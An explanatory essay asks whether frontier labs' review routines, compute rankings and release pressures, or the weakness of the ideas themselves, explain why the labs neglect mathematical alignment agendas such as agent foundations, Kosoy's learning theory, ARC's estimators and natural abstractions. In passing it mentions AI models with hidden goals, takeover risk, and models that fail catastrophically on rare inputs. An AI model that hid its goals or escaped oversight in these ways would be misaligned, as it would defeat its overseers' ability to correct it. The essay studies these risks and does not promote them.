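# Lab research workflows and the legibility filter on mathematical alignment ideas

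## The dispute and its terms

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, here mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs researchers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Most of the work these researchers publish studies existing models. They train a model, measure how it behaves, change something and measure again. The labs publish little mathematical alignment research, which tries to define what an agent or a learner is and then prove theorems about it. People disagree about why the labs publish so little of it.

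*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimizing its output. It attributes this work to the post-training teams at most labs. The survey's page on one of the mathematical programmes, *Natural abstractions*, gives an estimate of between 1 and 10. Both numbers are rough. The survey's compilers warn that they are specialists in almost none of the field and spent about two hours on each entry, and the larger number presumably includes many people whose main job is to make a product more useful. Still, the gap is at least fifty to one, so it would remain large even if the estimates were well off. The smaller number also appears to cover everyone on the programme, inside or outside the labs, so universities and charitable funders have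 left it small too.

One explanation, the workflow explanation, is that labs' routines and rewards, more than the merits of the ideas, keep out slow mathematical agendas. A slow mathematical agenda is a research programme that seeks definitions and theorems about agents or learning and may show nothing on current models for years. Such a programme fits badly in a lab that allocates computing power project by project, judges staff at regular reviews and releases models on a schedule. These routines favour visible results, meaning outputs that a research manager can judge at a review, such as a measured change in a current model. They could keep slow mathematical agendas out even where the managers involved are sympathetic.

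According to the quality explanation, labs passed over these agendas because the ideas were unsound, irrelevant to trained networks or intractable. An anonymous commenter made a version of this argument in a reply to *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay by Alex Altair, a researcher in one of the mathematical programmes. The commenter argued that most mathematics never finds a practical use, but people remember the exceptions and so overrate elegance as a guide to reality. The commenter also questioned why anyone should expect a theory of agency that explains nothing about humans or current models to hold for the first dangerous system.

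One position fits neither explanation neatly. Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory. His 2026 essay *Returning to ARC* is about going back to lead the organisation. In a discussion under the essay, he said that he considers one of the main arguments against a project like his own to be that developers are nowhere near the limits of existing methods, and that pushing those methods harder could greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A manager who believed this would pass over sound mathematics for a reason unrelated to review cycles.

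### Four mathematical agendas

Agent foundations is the attempt to define agency, goals and optimization mathematically. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has since retreated from it. Altair hopes to define precisely such things as a corrigible agent (roughly, one that accepts correction) or a powerful optimizer that does not improve itself explosively, and to prove theorems that would help engineers build them. The work consists of reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove conjectures. Altair sees no use for experiments at this stage, because current models do not display the phenomenon in question and a system that did would be too dangerous to build just for a test. After "three and change years" Altair had no theory definite enough to check, and would not have been surprised to need a few more years. A manager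 could not tell from that record whether the theory was close or would never come.

Safety by design means building AI that can be shown to be safe, for example by formal proof, instead of testing a trained model. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an example. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove a given design is aligned under certain assumptions, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the method as "desiderata-first": researchers write down precise criteria that would ensure an algorithm is safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them.

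Kosoy's agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the world, favours the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it lacks guarantees that learning theorists normally ask for. Kosoy gives an example in which action A leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave and action B leads to a good one, while in another possible world the two are swapped. The agent can find out which world it is in only by acting, and by then it may be trapped. Theorists usually guarantee a learner's performance by bounding its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the world from the start, but no useful bound exists here. Solving such problems produces theorems about idealized learners, not something to run on a current model. Kosoy was fairly optimistic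 that the agenda leads to a solution, found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time, and thought most of the work still lay ahead.

ARC's researchers stay closer to real neural networks. Their agenda grew out of heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof, such as treating two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are not. ARC describes its current aim as building estimators that predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, without relying on samples of its inputs and outputs. The central conjecture, called the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some such estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that architecture. This is attractive for safety because a model that behaves catastrophically once in a billion inputs will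 pass almost any test that runs it on samples, while an estimator working from the weights might still detect the danger.

ARC has an algorithm that beats random sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, on average over random weights. But training gives weights a structure that random ones lack, and the ARC researcher who wrote the account admits that the group does not fully understand how to find that structure and give it to an estimator in even one non-trivial case. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

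John Wentworth's agenda rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* summarizes as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If that is right, and someone can specify those abstractions mathematically, researchers could look inside an AI for a concept that humans share and direct the AI towards it. The agenda's most finished piece is a theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) about two agents, Alice and Bob. Both make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a different hidden variable. The only requirement on either variable is mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variable's value is known. The theorem addresses when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

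Alice can be certain exactly when her variable is also redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Any large chunk of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk carry no information about a distant one. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so any quantity that can be worked out from each observation alone can also be worked out from his variable. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless hers can be recovered from each. The result survives small errors in the conditions, which matters because the conditions rarely hold exactly.

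The theorem identifies which information two minds must share. It leaves open how a mind represents that information and what laws connect the resulting concepts. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes the search for the next step as "wide open". Wentworth and Lorell once sought a visible result by spending three or four months trying to build an image editor on the theory. They got little from it and afterwards called the project a mistake.

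### Why the work is slow

Nate Soares of MIRI explains the slowness by separating serial research, where each step waits for the last, from research that many people can do at once. Soares illustrates this with invented numbers, in which aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on side by side. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which hiring more people can't speed up. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the attempt fails, even if all 900 years of divisible work get done in exchange.

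Soares classes the close observation of current models as mostly divisible work and the search for the right concepts as mostly serial work. A field often has to build up around a slightly wrong framework before younger people trained in it can see how to replace it, and Soares doubts that many researchers working at once can fit several rounds of this into five years. A well-funded company therefore has an ordinary reason to prefer divisible work, because money can speed it up. The distinction also supports one of the better arguments for the quality explanation, that a theory that needs 25 years is of little use to a lab that expects to build dangerous systems in five.

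Not everyone who runs these agendas accepts that their work is serial. Kosoy rejects Soares's related claim that adding researchers to the same programme helps little, and says the learning-theoretic agenda has many well-specified problems that people could work on in parallel. ARC calls its work on estimators "extremely parallelizable", with one academic extending the results to transformers while another thinks about Turing machines, but its work on real-world data currently needs too much background to hand out. Wentworth's agenda is perhaps the most serial of the four at present, because nobody can divide up the next step until someone has worked out what it is.

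Parts of at least two agendas would move faster with more hiring, and labs are good at hiring, so slowness cannot be the whole reason they stay away. But a supply of cheap AI researchers would not simply remove the work that has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the usual assumption that each doubling of research effort speeds progress by a constant proportion, regardless of how much effort is already going in.

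### Two senses of legibility

Legibility is how easily someone outside a project can see that it is making progress. The outsider who matters most here is the research manager who decides whether the project continues. Pragmatic interpretability, which uses light tools to read or steer a model's internal states, is highly legible. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives its rationale as an "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting hidden goals. Three years of unfinished conjectures are close to the other extreme. A legibility filter is any process that selects ideas for their visible progress, whatever their eventual value. Lab project reviews, grant rounds and journals can all be legibility filters. Wentworth has argued that roughly this kind of selection operates across the whole alignment field.

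Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, used the same word in November 2025 to describe problems. In Dai's sense, a safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize and understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy an AI while the problem remains open. They may still deploy despite illegible problems, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Dai argues that solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is worth almost as much as solving it.

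The argument's weak point is its premise that leaders hold back when they can see an unsolved problem. Several readers of Dai's essay doubted this, since companies already release models with well-known flaws. Dai also anticipates a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that solving the less legible problem may first require solving a more legible one. On this view, researchers learn how to align future systems partly by working on present ones.

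The two senses overlap, because a problem that executives cannot grasp is also likely to puzzle managers and funders. But they differ often enough to need separating. ARC's estimators are hard for a manager to assess, but any executive can understand the danger they address, which is that a model fails catastrophically in a case nobody tested. A model organism, which is a model that researchers train to show a dangerous trait so that they can study it, may be legible in both senses, because it gives the manager a measurable result and the executive a demonstration. Dai's argument could be correct even if labs funded mathematics generously. From here on, "legibility" means how legible ideas are to the people who manage research, except in discussions of Dai's argument.

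### Three strengths of the workflow claim

People who blame labs' workflows may be making claims of very different strength. The strongest is that labs cannot do slow mathematical work at all, because their routines will break up any such project before it matures, whatever managers intend. This version is the easiest to refute, since a single lab team that sustained a theoretical programme for years and made progress would disprove it.

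A more moderate claim is that labs are disinclined to do the work. They can and occasionally do support it, but less often than it deserves, because the projects that survive review tend to be those with results to show. The rarity of such work cannot establish this alone, since bad ideas would be rare at labs too. Better evidence would be cases where lab researchers thought an idea promising but dropped it for lack of early results. Ignorance of the ideas is becoming a poor explanation at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, although a board seat does not come with a research budget.

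The mildest claim, which involves no accusation, is that labs are worse placed than others to do mathematical alignment research. A company with vast computing power and early access to new models has good reason to do the experiments that only it can do, and to leave the theorems to people who need little more than time. The present arrangement fits this claim. Kosoy combines posts at CORAL and ALTER, two organisations outside the labs, with doctoral research at the Technion in Israel, and ARC is a nonprofit. But work that labs had rejected for good reasons would also end up outside them, so where the research is done doesn't show whether the claim is true. The test is whether outside groups do this research better than a lab team with similar people and as many years would. If they do, the remedy is to fund them, and labs need not reform their reviews.

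## How selection for visible progress sorts research ideas

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, Wentworth argues that selection for visible progress has shaped the whole alignment field. The essay opens with the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are doing something similar, which he calls streetlighting: they work on easy problems instead of the ones that could decide humanity's survival. He doesn't try to prove that this is happening, and refers doubters to earlier writing by himself and Soares. The essay focuses on how the field could have ended up this way.

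### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two novices, Alice and Bob, recent computer science graduates of a middling university who enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors humans rely on. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard, but she correctly sees that she isn't making progress and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results, feels he is making progress and continues.

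In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter. This can happen without anyone in the story judging badly. Alice is right that she doesn't know how to make progress on the problem, and if she had stayed, her funders would have been right that she had produced nothing. Bob's funders are right that he is producing something. None of them can measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, so they go by what they can measure. As this repeats with each new entrant, the field fills with people like Bob.

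The same thing would happen if Bob's problem were the important one. Wentworth acknowledges in a parenthesis that, under this model, it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right ones to work on. This is a large concession, because the model explains why people end up doing easy work but gives no reason to think the easy work is a mistake.

Wentworth gives no figures on who leaves the field or why, but the replies to the essay include some anecdotal evidence. One commenter had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, legible work. Another said they had made several months-long attempts at the hard version of the problem, isolated and unfunded, and burned out each time. A third said they would have stopped grinding out papers sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. An organiser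 of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, wanted some of them to have a year or two of funding without a six-month grant deadline.

These accounts concern grants and training programmes, and Alice's story doesn't involve a lab either. Company routines such as OpenAI's project rankings, or promotion by measured results, may add further rounds of the same selection. But Alice left before any company could review her work. If Wentworth is right about her, mathematical alignment would be a small field even without the labs, and it does seem to be small outside them.

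Researchers can also drift towards measurable problems without pressure from a manager. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this drift across the sciences. AI techniques optimize numerical signals such as losses and rewards, so scientists who use them move towards problems they can quantify. The paper cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million research papers as evidence that this is already happening. In one of its examples, people set an AI system to improve a material's ionic conductivity, and the search leaves out the material's stability, ease of manufacture and environmental impact. Researchers with a powerful tool tend to look for problems that suit it. A frontier lab has more computing power and better models than almost anyone, so its researchers probably feel this pull more than most.

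### The chief executive's choice

Wentworth tells a second story about the labs themselves. He says he chose the characters' names for no particular reason, but they point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Paul Christiano. In the story, Sam runs an AI lab and wants to be the first to build artificial general intelligence. He also needs a safety strategy, perhaps as political cover, or perhaps because he is sincerely worried but prone to rationalizing. He consults two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and totally incompatible with a race. Paul's view, "if you squint just right", allows that racing may sometimes be good. Sam makes Paul's view the official one and keeps racing, and the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes.

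Wentworth presents this as a special case of the selection model, but it works differently. Sam chooses the view that fits his plans, regardless of visible progress. He could happily fund a slow mathematical programme as long as nobody had to stop training models in the meantime, but he would be much less happy with a quick, clear proof that his company should stop. A legibility filter would favour the proof over the slow programme. This difference matters for remedies because a longer review cycle would protect slow work from impatience but would not protect a conclusion the company dislikes.

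Christiano's career fits the story only loosely. He left OpenAI and founded ARC, and a lab that adopted his whole programme would have taken on a slow mathematical agenda. Labs may have kept the convenient part of his thinking and dropped the rest, as Wentworth suggests, or Christiano may have preferred to work at a nonprofit.

More pessimistic views of alignment circulate inside at least one lab. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for staff at Anthropic, and its acknowledgements include Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. The author is still considerably less pessimistic than Eliezer, and thinks most current language models are already pretty well aligned. But the document is evidence against the idea that a lab's staff hear only optimistic views. Anthropic has continued to train frontier models even with these concerns circulating among its staff.

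### Flinching away

This kind of selection acts on people who have already tried a hard problem. Wentworth thinks many never get that far, and he illustrates this with a third novice, Carol, who is also interested in ELK. She notices that if something tampers with the sensors, a problem may become undetectable. Trial and error then breaks down, and so does any training signal that relies on the sensors. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors. Within seconds she sees no way forward, and by reflex she turns back to something easier.

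Any reasons Carol gives for her work come afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it. She may say she is only aiming for useful marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He doubts that arguing helps, since someone who loses one rationalization will soon find another.

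The weakness of this account is that it can explain away almost any reply. A researcher who had thought about sensor tampering for a year and judged it intractable would give much the same reasons as Carol, and Wentworth cannot tell the two apart from outside. One commenter doubted that the flinch happens much, since the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. They also thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and wondered why Wentworth could not talk them out of it if he was right. Another replied that the flinch certainly happens, and that five years earlier people had admitted it more openly, saying that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends.

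The closest thing to an experiment is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Wentworth reports that participants apparently fell very reliably into one of Carol's habits, adding a simplifying assumption and claiming that the problem is impossible without it. This is some evidence that people do this with puzzles, but it doesn't show how many alignment researchers do it in their careers.

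Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see ways to make progress where others see none. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruism student clubs. Figures from the organisers of MATS are evidence against this explanation. Only about 20% of participants in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and student groups ranked below personal recommendations, social media posts and online courses as a source of applicants.

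At ILIAD, a theory conference he admired, he found that the field was not selecting away researchers who see footholds, because many of them "were in fact doing work and making progress". He does not say so, but if this is right, the filter is hardest on people who are stuck, and a mathematician who keeps proving theorems may get through it. A lab manager might still not recognize a theorem as progress.

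### What a year without results tells us

Supporters of the quality explanation can point out that the labs have had years to take up the mathematical agendas and mostly have not. The strength of this evidence against the agendas depends on how often a good idea of that kind would have produced visible results by now.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 100 empirical ideas and 100 mathematical ones, and half of each kind are sound, meaning they would eventually help. An empirical idea produces a visible result within a year with probability 0.95 if it is sound and 0.40 if it is not. For a mathematical idea, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20. After a year, an average of 2.5 sound empirical ideas and 30 unsound ones have no visible result, so an empirical idea without one has a 2.5 in 32.5 chance of being sound, or about 8%. Among the mathematical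 ideas, an average of 35 sound ones and 40 unsound ones have no visible result, so the chance is 35 in 75, or about 47%, barely lower than the initial 50%.

| Illustrative figures | Empirical idea | Mathematical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visible result in a year, if sound | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of a visible result in a year, if unsound | 40% | 20% |
| Chance the idea is sound, after a result | 70% | 60% |
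| Chance the idea is sound, after no result | 8% | 47% |
| Share of sound ideas lost by dropping all without a result | 5% | 70% |

A manager who drops every idea without a result after a year applies the same rule to both kinds, but loses 5% of the sound empirical ideas and 70% of the sound mathematical ones. The losses compound if ideas must produce a new result every year to survive. If each year is independent of the last, about 87 empirical ideas remain for every mathematical one after four reviews, although the two kinds began equally numerous and equally good. A staffing gap of fifty to one could therefore arise without any difference in merit, or because the mathematics was bad, and the size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

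On the same assumptions, it would take nearly nineteen years without a visible result to lower belief in the mathematical idea as far as one such year lowers belief in the empirical one. Defenders of the mathematical idea can fairly say that a lack of visible results is weak evidence against it, but it should bother them too that a visible result would raise belief only to 60%. A funder deciding whether to continue needs other evidence, for instance from having someone competent read the mathematics.

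If a lab's researchers studied an idea and found a flaw, the lab's refusal to pursue it is evidence against the idea beyond its lack of results. If the manager looked only at results, the refusal adds no new information. Refusals may also share a source. Kosoy argued in a reply to Wentworth's essay that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was doomed. If ten labs and funders took their view from MIRI, their refusals would be closer to one independent judgment than ten.

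Critics of the mathematical agendas might argue that a sound theory usually yields a few intermediate theorems quickly, so 0.60 is a better figure than 0.30. A year without visible progress would then lower belief from 50% to 33%. Or they might reject the even starting odds. Someone who initially gives the mathematical idea a 10% chance still gives it about 9% after such a year, and would have passed it over with or without a review. Much of the disagreement over the two explanations may come down to these starting odds, which a year without visible progress hardly changes.

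### How closely visibility tracks value

The filter does harm only where early visible progress is a poor predictor of an idea's eventual value. If sound ideas nearly always show early results and unsound ones rarely do, dropping ideas without early results is ordinary quality control. The workflow and quality explanations are then both true, since the lab's routines removed an idea that was worth dropping.

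In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares gives a reason to think that visible progress is only weakly connected to real progress in alignment generally. He argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. If he is right, a lab's reviews don't deserve much trust, but a more patient committee would be no better at telling the difference. It would fund whatever looked deep, and so would select a different kind of fake solution.

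Wentworth's argument works only if the connection is weak for empirical work too. Otherwise Bob's toy results would count in Bob's favour. The essay assumes this, but his opponents dispute it. He defended it in an exchange with Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, who listed several kinds of work on current models that might turn out well, including model organisms, the study of why networks generalize as they do, reward models that hold up under heavy optimization, and ways for humans to supervise AI systems with the help of debate. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than humans, then made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn. He rated interpretability higher, and thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time. Labs do a lot of interpretability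 work with visible results, so even Wentworth does not think the filter removes everything of value.

His test is whether work will still be relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can now predict. The test is sensible, but anyone applying it must guess what the rest of the solution looks like, and people who disagree about Bob will guess differently.

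In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai extends the worry from ideas to problems, arguing that illegible problems are likely to be neglected. One commenter suggested that legibility might track importance fairly well, in which case Dai's advice would pull scarce talent away from urgent problems and into navel-gazing. The commenter asked for examples of alignment problems that once seemed obscure and were now plainly important. A good list would be direct evidence that legibility and importance are only weakly connected. Dai later published a list of problems he had tried to make legible and said that some had become more so, which partly answers the request.

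Wentworth made a stronger claim in reply to Dai. He thinks the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and his main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If this were generally true, a visible result would be a bad sign, and a filter that kept such results would do worse than picking ideas at random, but one example is not enough to show that.

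### Working where the light is

The drunk in the joke can be right to search under the lamp. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance the keys are under the lamp, where he would certainly find them, and an 80% chance they are in the park, where he would find them in the dark one time in twenty. Searching under the lamp succeeds 20% of the time and searching the park 4%. The park is the better choice only when the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls below about 5%. Wentworth evidently believes the chance is that low for most current work. A reviewer who returned to the essay a year later disagreed and stood by an earlier objection that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritizing tractable problems. The reviewer did agree that people at labs have incentives to think alignment is easy.

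Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One commenter noted that the lists of core hard problems Wentworth points to all differ from one another, and that Christiano once wrote out 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Someone who sticks to the hard problem may therefore be sticking to the wrong one. The commenter guessed that such perseverance had set the field back about as much as streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy to work on, and pointed to the agendas of 2018 that have seen little progress since. Mathematicians may also favor problems that are easy to work on. Another reader quoted a 2017 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that theory usually arrives after the invention it explains, because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena.

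Gao's broader objection was that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing towards general AI, yet the technology has still advanced alarmingly fast. Bad incentives therefore don't prove that a field has no good work. Wentworth accepted this, but answered that in alignment the most successful work is among the worst. Gao replied that the same had been true of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the company's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, because making models bigger did not seem novel. This is a good example of a filter missing something important, but it doesn't support the workflow explanation much, because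 the idea was empirical, and academics neglected it while a frontier lab backed it.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who thinks mathematical alignment research is neglected, tractable and potentially crucial. He helped organise ILIAD, the conference Wentworth held up as a model. He was flattered by the praise but uneasy about being drafted into what he called a culture war. He thought blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly and uninformed, and he worried that antagonizing people would make it harder to advocate for theory. He wrote that in many possible futures, theory comes too late or cannot deliver, while ordinary empirical methods work. Where theory does succeed, he expects it to do so by engaging with mundane experiments.

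He also passed on a comment from Adam Shai, another researcher who doubts the mainstream. Shai thinks that people who disagree with the usual approach have to show that theirs is better, and that turning an idea into a concrete experiment or model is one of the main ways to find out whether you have been fooling yourself. On this view, a demand for visible results helps theorists if they have enough time to meet it.

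One person who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that empirical safety work is valuable but agreed with Wentworth about where the next researcher should go. Far more people already do empirical work, so an extra person adds less there than in theory, even if Bob's work is worthwhile.

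## Compute allocation, project rankings and release schedules

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set the direction for a research staff of about 500 and have much of the say over where new researchers and chips go. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025), Chen said that every one to two months the two men go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one as deeply as they can, and rank them. They then allocate computing power, or compute, according to the rankings. Chen regards the allocation as one of the ways staff learn the company's priorities.

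### From 300 projects to a few bets

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI wants to spend three years on a theory of corrigible agents. The project becomes one row in the spreadsheet. Giving every row ten minutes would take Chen and Pachocki 50 hours per ranking, so most projects can't get much more than ten minutes each time. Over three years, the theory would go through between 18 and 36 rankings. Chen doesn't say that a project needs a new result for each one, and a good project might hold its place for years without any. But if projects without news tend to slip down the list, even small drops would accumulate over that many rankings.

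Chen finds it hardest to tell people that their project is one "we just can't fund right now". He thinks good leaders have to do this, make clear which types of results move the research programme forward, and put everything else second. Researchers don't always accept the decision, and Chen says they are creative about making backroom deals for chips.

Ranking projects frequently does not necessarily favour quick products. Chen says OpenAI could always ship a small update that puts it ahead of a competitor for a few weeks or months, but he thinks this is a poor way to do research in the long term. He would rather find the next paradigm, and he says OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. This exploration is mostly a search for new ways to make models more capable, so the corrigibility theorist should not expect much from it.

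By June 2026, Chen was saying that OpenAI had fewer top priorities and was directing compute to them more firmly, as he described in Latent Space's interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). Each research organization within the company has perhaps three to five bets on the main roadmap, which get large amounts of compute. Chen named three such organizations: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. If those are the only three, the company has between 9 and 15 main bets, though the longer list of projects may well continue below them. Managers also have flexible pools of compute, which they can use for ideas they believe in or to adjust the allocations from above.

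Post-training is the work that turns a raw model into a usable product. A theory of corrigible agents would therefore compete with work that the next release needs for one of a handful of places. The theorist could also ask a manager for help from a flexible pool, but Chen describes these pools as containing compute, which a theorist hardly needs. The theorist needs a salary and permission to work undisturbed, and Chen doesn't mention a flexible pool of people.

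A third way for an idea to enter the core roadmap is through undirected research. Chen says that parts of the roadmap began this way, and that he and his colleagues like being proven wrong with "cold hard evidence". An experimenter can provide that evidence as a graph, but if a theorist brings a theorem, somebody still has to work out what it is evidence of.

Pachocki described the criteria behind the rankings in April 2026 in another podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. OpenAI reserves a large share of its compute for the methods it considers most scalable, even when the same compute could speed up many smaller projects a little. Otherwise, the company could easily divide its effort among too many projects and neglect what matters most. For each method, Pachocki asks whether the researchers understand it, whether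 it will scale, and whether they can build on it later.

Slow mathematics does better on these questions than one might expect, because its purpose is understanding and mathematicians build on theorems for a very long time. If scaling means that a method improves with more compute, slow mathematics does poorly on it, because most theories of agency don't improve that way.

This preference for scalable methods is older than ChatGPT. When Pachocki joined OpenAI in early 2017, it felt to him like an academic lab that pursued many ideas without much thought for scale. After the first GPT models, the company bought much larger computers and began to judge basic research by whether it could scale. The preference began as a belief about how AI makes progress, and that belief has held up well, though commercial pressure may have since strengthened the preference.

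### Complaints from staff and Chen's reply

The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from February 2026, draws on interviews with ten current and former employees. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to top executives for compute "credits", as they do at other large technology companies. Several people close to OpenAI said that in recent months researchers not working on language models had often received no credits, or too few to validate their ideas.

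Members of the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other kinds of research, but in practice "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said that original research was hard to do and that life outside the central teams was becoming more political.

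The report connects the shift to competition. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. A former employee described a "cut-throat race" among companies that want the best model every quarter. Chen had said in the Core Memory interview, days after Gemini 3 came out, that the important thing was not to get caught up in the competition.

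Chen rejected the employees' account. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research was still central to OpenAI and still took up most of its compute and investment. He said hundreds of projects started by researchers, not executives, were exploring long-term questions beyond any single product. He also disputed that products and research conflict, arguing that putting research to use improves the science because researchers get feedback faster and have to be more rigorous. He said the company had never been more confident in its long-term roadmap, which aims at an automated researcher.

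Chen had said much the same in December, two months before the report came out. Pachocki similarly says that most of the research organization's work has looked beyond ChatGPT and has increasingly separated from short-term product strategy. As evidence, he says that OpenAI's researchers had been building towards capabilities such as coding for some time, but the company treated coding products as secondary, while Anthropic got to that market early. If the researchers had simply served the product plan, they would not have been so far ahead of it.

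Chen and the employees may both be right, because a long-term project can still be about language models. If most exploratory compute goes into new ways of training such models, Chen is correct about the majority and the employees are correct about what it is like to work on something else. Only a breakdown of the compute by subject could show how far each account is true. Both sides also have reasons to favor their own account, since some of the employees had left unhappily and Chen needs to recruit researchers.

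The Sora team's complaint, at least, turned out to be well founded. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which accompanied the launch of the Astra model in 2026, Brockman says OpenAI is "so compute bottlenecked" that it has to cut projects. It cancelled Sora because it could not make entertainment a priority, though Brockman still calls Sora amazing technology. He considers such decisions painful but necessary.

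Two of the departures in the Financial Times report had little to do with compute. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left after suggesting that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. His complaint resembles Wentworth's story of the chief executive who adopts whichever view suits his plans. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, left and then joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said she had been given an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

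### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

The most prominent researcher to leave was Jerry Tworek, who had worked on GPT-4 and ChatGPT and led the reasoning models team. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes his farewell message, in which he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". One of these was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. According to people close to Tworek, OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and the disagreement ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

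A few days after announcing in January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, Tworek gave an interview about it. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) summarizes his view that high-risk, pioneering work became hard to continue as OpenAI, like large AI companies in general, grew more conservative. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports the three reasons he gave. Companies, he said, must always look strong to keep their users and justify their spending on chips. Organization charts divide researchers into teams with fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to work across teams. Pay has become so high that people don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

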